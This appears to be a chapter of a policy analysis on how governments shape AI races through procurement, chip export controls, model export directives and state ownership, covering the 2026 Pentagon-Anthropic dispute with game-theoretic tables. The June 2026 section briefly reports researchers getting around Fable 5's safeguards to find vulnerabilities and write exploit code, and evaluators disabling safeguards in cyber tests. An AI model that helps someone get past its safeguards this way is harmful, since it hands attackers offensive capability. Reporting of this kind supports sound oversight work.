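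If only a winner with a safety level of at least 0.4 can receive the contract, a follower that rushes ahead at just under 0.2 gets nothing extra. The leader can then return to 0.4, and the government pays it for doing so. The condition removes the harm done by the contract, but it does not raise safety above 0.4, because the follower can still overtake and forgo the contract, as it could before the government offered one.

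Such a contract can make the race safer than no contract would if neither lab knows who is ahead. In the version of the Armstrong model where teams have no information on capabilities, two teams with μ and enmity both at 0.5 each choose a safety level of 0.5. A contract worth 0.5 to any winner lowers this to 0.375. If the contract is open only to a winner with a safety level of at least 0.7, both teams can settle at 0.7. Each then has an even chance of getting the contract and an expected payoff of 0.7. A team that went below the standard would lose its chance at the contract, and its expected payoff would be at most about 0.53.

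When the labs do know who is ahead, the government has to give the follower something to lose. It could split the 0.5 into two contracts of 0.25, open to any lab with a safety level of at least 0.6, whether the lab finishes first or second. If the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6, the follower's expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6. If the follower dropped just below 0.6 to overtake, it would lose its contract and its expected payoff would be slightly less than 0.6.

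| Contract | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 to any winner | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 to a winner at 0.4 or above | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 to each lab at 0.6 or above | 0.8 | 20% |

The last two contracts work only if the government measures safety before it pays and wants a careful supplier. A government with other priorities can attach conditions that are unrelated to safety or that penalise a lab for its precautions.

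### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished a lab for refusing one of its conditions. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed some uses that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to replace its limits with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

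On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without its limits on their use, a form of state control short of ownership.

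Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3, Hegseth issued formal designations against the company under two procurement laws. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that no US company had publicly received this designation before.

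Amodei argued that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department's case rests largely on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He objected to a supplier imposing limits beyond the law's, and warned that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connected this episode to the January capture of Venezuela's president. Amodei had told the department before the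 designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The department has a reasonable argument even if Anthropic meant no harm. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know beforehand what a system will do. But this uncertainty is a better reason to choose another supplier than to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

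### Two courts and two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond in advance, and had misapplied the first of the two laws. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. Lin also noted that Michael had told Anthropic on March 4 that they were "very close" to a deal. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

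On September 25, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department under the second law. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) noted that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, so it did not matter that Anthropic's motives were good. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the department acted only when contract negotiations failed (passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

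Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, which would exclude a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

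Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider on October 13. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

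The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms don't allow weapons development, although weapons developers are a large part of the department's supply chain.

### What the threat does to a lab's choice

A lab that turns down a customer's terms normally loses only the contract. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that meant only $2 billion, the loss would be ten times the contract's maximum value.

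A small game shows how such a threat can change a lab's decision. Two labs each value their usage limits at 0.3, because of their principles, staff or reputation with other customers. The government has a contract worth 0.5 and prefers a lab without limits. If both labs keep their limits or both drop them, they share the contract. If only one drops them, it takes the whole contract. The government may also impose a penalty of 0.3 on a lab that keeps its limits alone. It doesn't penalize the labs if both keep their limits, because that would leave it with no supplier.

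| One lab's choice | Its payoff if the rival keeps its limits | Its payoff if the rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep limits, no penalty | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Keep limits, with penalty for refusing alone | 0.55 | 0 |
| Drop limits | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Each lab keeps its limits whatever the other does if there is no penalty, but with the penalty it keeps them only if it expects its rival to do the same. The penalty therefore creates two equilibria, one in which both labs keep their limits and one in which both drop them, and the labs prefer the first. A law that forbade the disputed uses would protect both labs from being undercut. An agreement between the labs to refuse together might also protect them, but it could raise the same antitrust questions as an agreement to slow down.

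The threat also has to be believable. A lab whose rival has dropped its limits would give in only if it thought the chance of being penalised was more than one in six. Lin's ruling lowers that estimate for every lab that negotiates with the government, and the appeals ruling raises it. National Law Review notes that the appeals court's interpretation could apply to other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

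The department also lost something by carrying out the threat. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his officials now had 180 days to remove it. A government might accept such a loss to influence the next lab it deals with, and Lin did find that the department wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court gave a simpler explanation, that the department was removing a risk to its own operations.

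For a threat to change a lab's behaviour, the lab must also be able to avoid punishment by complying. Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that accepting the terms on February 27 would not alone have spared Anthropic, because officials would still have feared secret changes to the model. If she was right, other labs may learn more about the danger of criticising the government in public than about the value of accepting a clause.

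### How rivals respond

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. In the game, a lab that values its limits at 0.3 would not drop them to take a contract that its rival had refused, because it would get 0.50 by dropping them and 0.55 by keeping them. It would drop them only if it valued them at less than 0.25.

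OpenAI's deal doesn't show that the company gave up limits it would otherwise have kept. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater", though Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its main rival's contract. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson expected in dissent that the pressure would continue whoever replaced Anthropic, since the new supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

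Excluding a lab can also affect the wider race, depending on which lab it is. In the two-lab example, if only the follower is eligible for the contract of 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, just as it does when both labs are eligible, because the follower's temptation is the same. If the government excludes the follower instead, the leader can hold a safety level of 0.4. A government that excludes the leading lab because of its usage terms could therefore make the race more dangerous, even without meaning to influence how carefully anyone develops AI.

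It is hard to tell how much Anthropic lost by refusing. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic's stock listing on November 19 raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier listing. The government had already argued in court that Anthropic's rising valuation showed the company was unharmed. Lin answered that her injunction of March 26 had suspended the measures. Investors were also valuing a company with many other customers, and no one knows what it would have been worth without the dispute.

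The case doesn't show how a typical government would behave either, because it involves one lab and one administration. The administration also did not act as a single player. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation. In June, the government used another kind of power over Anthropic by sending it an export directive.

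### Usage limits and safety in development

The dispute is also weak evidence about corner-cutting, because it concerns usage limits, which restrict what a customer may do with the finished product. The safety level in a race model depends on how carefully the lab builds and tests its AI. A lab could drop its ban on autonomous weapons and spend more on alignment, or keep the ban and rush its testing.

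Judge Lin's order lists training, automatic safeguards and the usage policy as separate protections, and finds that the military usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see the department's prompts. If the department had won the argument over the contract, it could have used the same model under different terms.

The D.C. Circuit counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk, and noted that they had stopped government users from completing tasks. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. The appeals court also reasoned that the department would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour each time it trained one.

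On that reading, a lab could risk its government business by how it trains a model as well as by the terms it sets. A lab that wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer would have a reason to train its models to refuse less. Whether that made them more dangerous would depend on which refusals it removed and whether it used the same training for the models it sold to everyone else.

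## The government as gatekeeper of chips and models

Even when a government buys nothing from AI labs, it can influence them by controlling what they can buy and whom they can serve. Export restrictions on AI chips change how far its own labs are ahead of foreign ones, while restrictions on finished models change who can use them and how much the labs earn. The government can also change the price or supply of computing power at home, which affects how much its labs spend on performance and on safety.

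### The price of computing power at home

In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each lab divides the computing power it buys between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productively the lab uses its computing power, while α and β measure how quickly the results improve as it buys more. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so an s of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. A 1% rise in performance lowers s by about θ%. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a lead helps but does not guarantee a win. In the basic version, any lab can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race.

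For identical labs that pay the same price, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ is below α/β, which was 1 in the square-root case described earlier. This is because doubling both kinds of spending multiplies s by 2^(α − θβ), which is more than 1 only when θ is below that ratio. For some products θ may be negative. Few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so a maker of self-driving cars may have to improve performance and safety together.

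The subsidies in this model lower the price of all of a lab's computing power, and the lab decides how much of it to use for safety. A subsidy for safety work alone would have a different effect. Take two identical labs with α and β at 0.5, θ and B at 1, and A at 10. Let computing power cost 1 per unit, and let a disaster cost each lab as much as a win is worth. Solving the model's equations with these numbers gives the following results:

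| Subsidy | Computing power for safety | Computing power for performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.054 | 0.050 | 16.7% |
| Half price for all computing power | 0.109 | 0.099 | 16.7% |
| Half price for safety work only | 0.095 | 0.060 | 14.2% |

The general discount doesn't change the risk because θ equals α/β. The discount on safety work reduces it by only 2.5 percentage points. The labs buy 74% more computing power for safety, but also 21% more for performance, since extra performance adds less risk once their systems are safer.

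The government would also have to check what the labs do with the subsidised chips, because the same chips can be used for safety or performance work. A lab that secretly used them for performance would turn the safety subsidy into a general discount. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing power. Such contracts would also depend on the government being able to measure safety.

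If a government can help only one lab, it's hard to know which one to help. Jensen and colleagues test a half-price offer when one lab is twice as productive as the other. When capability makes safety moderately harder, the offer does the most good if it goes to the more productive lab, which can then stay ahead without skimping on safety. When capability makes safety much harder, the government does better to offer nothing. When capability and safety hardly conflict, helping the stronger lab can push the weaker one to cut corners on safety, and a disaster there is as bad as one at the stronger lab.

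Helping the more careful lab isn't always safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a lab that thinks safety is hard than a rival that thinks it is trivial. When the labs' views are closer, the subsidy may do more good at the less careful one. Helping a lab that is careful because it has more to lose from a disaster can also backfire if its rival cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, but did not prove that they hold in general.

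### A chip control in the two-lab race

An export control makes computing power scarcer for foreign labs only, so it works much like a subsidy for domestic ones. Suppose the leader in the two-lab example is American and the follower is Chinese. The lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader can hold a safety level of 0.4. The US government then stops the follower from buying American chips.

| What happens | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
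|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The control widens the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The control widens the lead and doubles enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The follower builds its own chip supply and narrows the lead | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

If China does not respond, the control doubles the leader's safety level. But the control might also convince the Chinese lab that an American win would be as bad for it as a disaster, which would raise enmity to 1 and cancel the benefit. The enmity that matters here is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake and is also the lab that the control hurts. The control makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

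If China builds its own chip supply and narrows the lead to 0.1, the race becomes more dangerous than it was before the control. But new chip factories take years to build, and the race might end first. Suppose the lead is 0.4 until the factories open and 0.1 afterwards. The control then reduces the overall risk only if the race has more than a one-in-three chance of ending before they open. A model that held China's chip supply and enmity fixed would make the control look better than it is.

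### Who decides whether chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later, it extended the rules to chips designed to be just weak enough to escape them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Chinese companies could therefore still rent computing power from data centres in countries such as Singapore.

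In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, in return for a 25% fee. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January, under which officials judge each application individually instead of presuming refusal. The rule limits China to half as many of the chips as American customers buy and bars its military from using them.

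Critics feared that the sales would erode the American lead. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, argued that selling chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from working harder to catch up, as Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) reports. In the example's terms, the critics expected a ban to keep the lead near 0.4, while Sacks worried that a ban would eventually reduce it to 0.1.

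The Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on April 22 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them. In July, a US official told Congress that exports were still "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

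China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licences*, reports that each company's US licence probably allowed it up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped deliveries. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю*, citing Reuters, says that Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was final.

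Beijing had limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, a dependence Sacks hoped to prolong. His policy could work only if the Chinese government cooperated. A model of chip controls therefore needs at least two gatekeepers, one government that decides whether its companies may sell and another that decides whether its companies may buy.

Chinese companies may also have influenced the American conditions. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, a congressional committee heard testimony on December 2 that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions early in the year. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed on their position. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved shipments of nearly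 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, many times the number China had allowed in by then.

### The November rule on rented computing power

In mid-November, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Suppliers of advanced chips to a data centre now need a licence if they know the data centre will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 H200s, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a frontier training run may need.

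The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already provide these customers with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

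The Commerce Department announced that it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign that agencies disagreed. The law firm also doubts that the department has the authority for every part of the rule. Congress has considered a bill to let the department regulate remote access but has not passed it.

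China's foreign ministry said the rule broke understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributed the rule's timing to a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. If he is right, the US government was responding more to domestic politics than to any change in the race.

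The rule still depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on officials to verify a chip's final use, detect shipments through third countries and prevent remote access, but don't give them the means to do any of this. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but it opposes a bill that would require such checks.

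### Whether the controls widened the gap

In the two-lab example, a chip control makes the race safer only if it widens the lead in capability, so the number of chips blocked doesn't show whether it worked. Chinese labs have much less computing power. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese labs lack computing power partly because of export controls and partly because they have less capital.

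The difference in capability looks much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed the best American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

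The gap can be wider for particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. On a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities, it never gained full control by running code of its choice, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users might get less from those models than these results suggest.

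*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the controls have not produced a lasting lead, and that Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, using cloud services and speeding up their own research. It cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls hindered innovation at the affected firms. But innovation at chip companies differs from capability at AI labs, and a chip company can innovate while still making too few chips.

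Critics of the controls also point to the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which built its V3 and R1 models with Nvidia's H800 chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes these models as an example of Chinese labs making better use of limited hardware. But Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the early rules, so DeepSeek's success is partly evidence that those rules were loose.

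The average gap of seven months could mean that the controls did little, or that the gap would have been smaller without them. We can't tell which, because no one has observed how Chinese labs would have done with unrestricted access to chips. The evidence fits best with controls that have held Chinese labs back somewhat, but it doesn't show that they came close to doubling the lead.

The evidence that China can't quickly replace American chips is better. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that US controls on chipmaking equipment make it costlier for China to mass-produce chips, and that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The equipment controls may therefore do more to keep the lead from shrinking to 0.1 than the chip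 controls do to widen it to 0.4.

### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026, the US government used export controls on a finished model for the first time. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either version. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the central passage, which applied to any foreign person "wherever located", including those in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic,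 2026).

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

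On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster reports of safeguard failures and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation. Still, the threat of an export control gives a lab a strong reason to agree to pre-release reviews, which the White House had made voluntary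 only ten days before the directive.

OpenAI seems to have drawn that conclusion. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26, the day of the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. OpenAI had shown the model to officials beforehand and limited the release at their request, though it had received no directive of its own.

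The legal basis for the directive was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to treat access to a model as an export, because the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued. The office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking the department which laws it relied on and whether it had followed the required procedure. If labs doubt that a court would uphold such an order, they have less reason to plan around it.

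### How a gate changes the race

The directive stopped customers from using the models but did not directly stop Anthropic from developing new ones. It also covered foreign employees, however, and a lab that can't use its best model may do research more slowly. Any delay was at most 19 days, about a tenth of the seven-month average gap between American and Chinese models. If a gate shortened the leader's lead over a foreign follower by a tenth, the lead in the two-lab example would fall from 0.2 to 0.18. The leader's safety level would drop to 0.36, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 64%.

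Between two American labs, a gate can have the opposite effect. If the government publishes a safety standard of 0.7 and delays any lab below it long enough to lower that lab's capability score by 0.15, the delay works as well as the expected fine of 0.15 in the earlier example. The leader can keep its safety level at 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30% without the government having to collect a fine.

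A gate has this effect only if labs know the standard when they decide how careful to be. Anthropic said that the June 12 letter gave no details of the security concern, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a failure of a model's safeguards was. The company has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each technique for getting around safeguards by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily people could discover and use it. A government could use such a scale to announce in advance which failures would close the gate, though the labs would have helped write the test they must pass.

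### Foreign users and open-weight models

Woodward and Rogoyski note that the directive cut off businesses and governments in allied countries from the models without warning or compensation under their contracts. They conclude that the United States can withdraw frontier AI from an ally within days. Few countries can replace it themselves, because two states control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and the cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

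Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing facilities and keep open-weight models in reserve. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, American export controls may send customers to the labs they are supposed to hold back. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models when a lab should withhold open weights that rivals could replace, adds that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a lab from publishing one it has already trained.

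China's government could also become a gatekeeper of models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, its rules for AI services cover deployment at home but give it no power to recall copies held abroad. If it barred Chinese labs from publishing new models, a country that relied on their models as a reserve would get no new versions. But unlike Fable 5's customers, who had no copies of that model, the country could keep running the versions it had already downloaded.

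## The government as owner or rival developer

The June directive cut Anthropic off from its customers, but Anthropic's shareholders still owned the model. A government can go further by taking a share of a lab's earnings, taking over the lab, or building frontier AI itself. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman as saying in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI" were a government project, although he thought this unlikely on the current path. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work.

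People use the word "nationalization" for several different things, and each changes a different part of a race model.

| Form | What the state does | What changes in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalization | Gains control over private labs through many separate measures, without taking ownership | Depends on the measures |
| Public-private project | Pools the labs' staff and computing power in one project that it helps to run | Fewer competitors |
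| Seizure before the race is won | Takes over labs that are still racing | The state makes the labs' choices |
| Seizure after the race is won | Takes the winner's AI or profits | Winning is worth less |
| Public lab | Builds its own lab to compete with private ones | One more competitor, with different goals |

### Control without ownership

Soft nationalization is a 2024 forecast about the United States. The US government treats technological superiority as a matter of national security, so it will probably want more control over AI as AI becomes more useful for war and espionage. But buying or seizing the labs would be expensive and hard to defend in court. Several belong to companies worth trillions of dollars and are closely tied to the rest of the business. Many policymakers also credit private competition for the American lead.

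The government can get most of what it wants from AI developers without full ownership, which would be a last resort. It could place permanent liaison officers in labs, approve large training runs, vet customers, classify research or require security clearances. It could also demand board seats or a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions.

The term "soft nationalization" covers too much. Banks and drug companies also face inspectors, and few people would call them nationalized. A more useful question is who has the final say over what a lab trains and releases. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the disputes of early 2026, takes this view and concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway" in the United States.

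The Cairo Review predicts that government control will grow in stages. The government would first use reports and evaluations to see what labs are doing. It would then gain a say in some training runs and releases, and later bring labs into classified work and secure facilities. The review order of June 2026 belongs mainly to the first stage, and the Fable 5 directive was an improvised step into the second.

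According to the Cairo Review, four events could push Washington further toward control of AI labs: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. China's government has less need to seize labs because it can already steer them through procurement, licensing and the allocation of computing power. It also has reason to be careful, because a lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to chips.

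The 2024 forecast included government shareholdings. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% of the big AI companies. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, reports that President Trump said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, quotes Trump as saying that a partnership with the public would be "a beautiful thing".

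OpenAI then considered giving the government a much smaller stake of 5%, without the board seats that Sanders wanted (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*). Altman reportedly wanted all the leading AI companies to give up such a stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). A source had said in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration.

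The administration has made similar deals elsewhere. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat. By November 2026 the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counted 41 companies in which the government had taken or announced a stake, though 22 of those deals had only been announced. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India may also take a small stake in an AI company, Sarvam, in return for public support.

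A shareholding could make a government a stricter regulator or a more lenient one. In the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, calls stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry seriously. But the government also loses money when a rule lowers the value of its shares. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin sees a related problem in military contracting, where it is unclear who should get the contract if the Pentagon owns part of one company and a competitor offers a better price.

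### Why firms might race for a prize they would rather not exist

Whether a government should buy, merge or compete with labs depends partly on how the number of labs affects the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe that harms every firm.

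More firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size, but they keep racing above that size even though achieving AGI then has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

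A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. The share of its computing power that a firm puts into speed determines how soon it is likely to finish, and also equals the probability that its AGI causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 1 in a disaster. A firm that put all its computing power into speed would take ten years on average to finish, and firms discount the future by 10% a year.

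| Number of firms | Risk of disaster | Risk if every firm has ten times the computing power | Each firm's expected payoff, without the extra computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | −0.07 |

The critical size here is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.07, but a firm that dropped out would expect to lose 0.13, because it would give up its chance to win while the other four could still cause a disaster.

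The table also shows why extra resources can help or harm. With two firms, each benefits from AGI on balance, and they hurry partly to get it sooner. Extra computing power already brings AGI closer, so they can put more into safety. With five firms, AGI is bad for each of them, and they slow down a little to postpone it. Slowing down gains them less time when they have more computing power, so they shift towards speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, while the effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical size.

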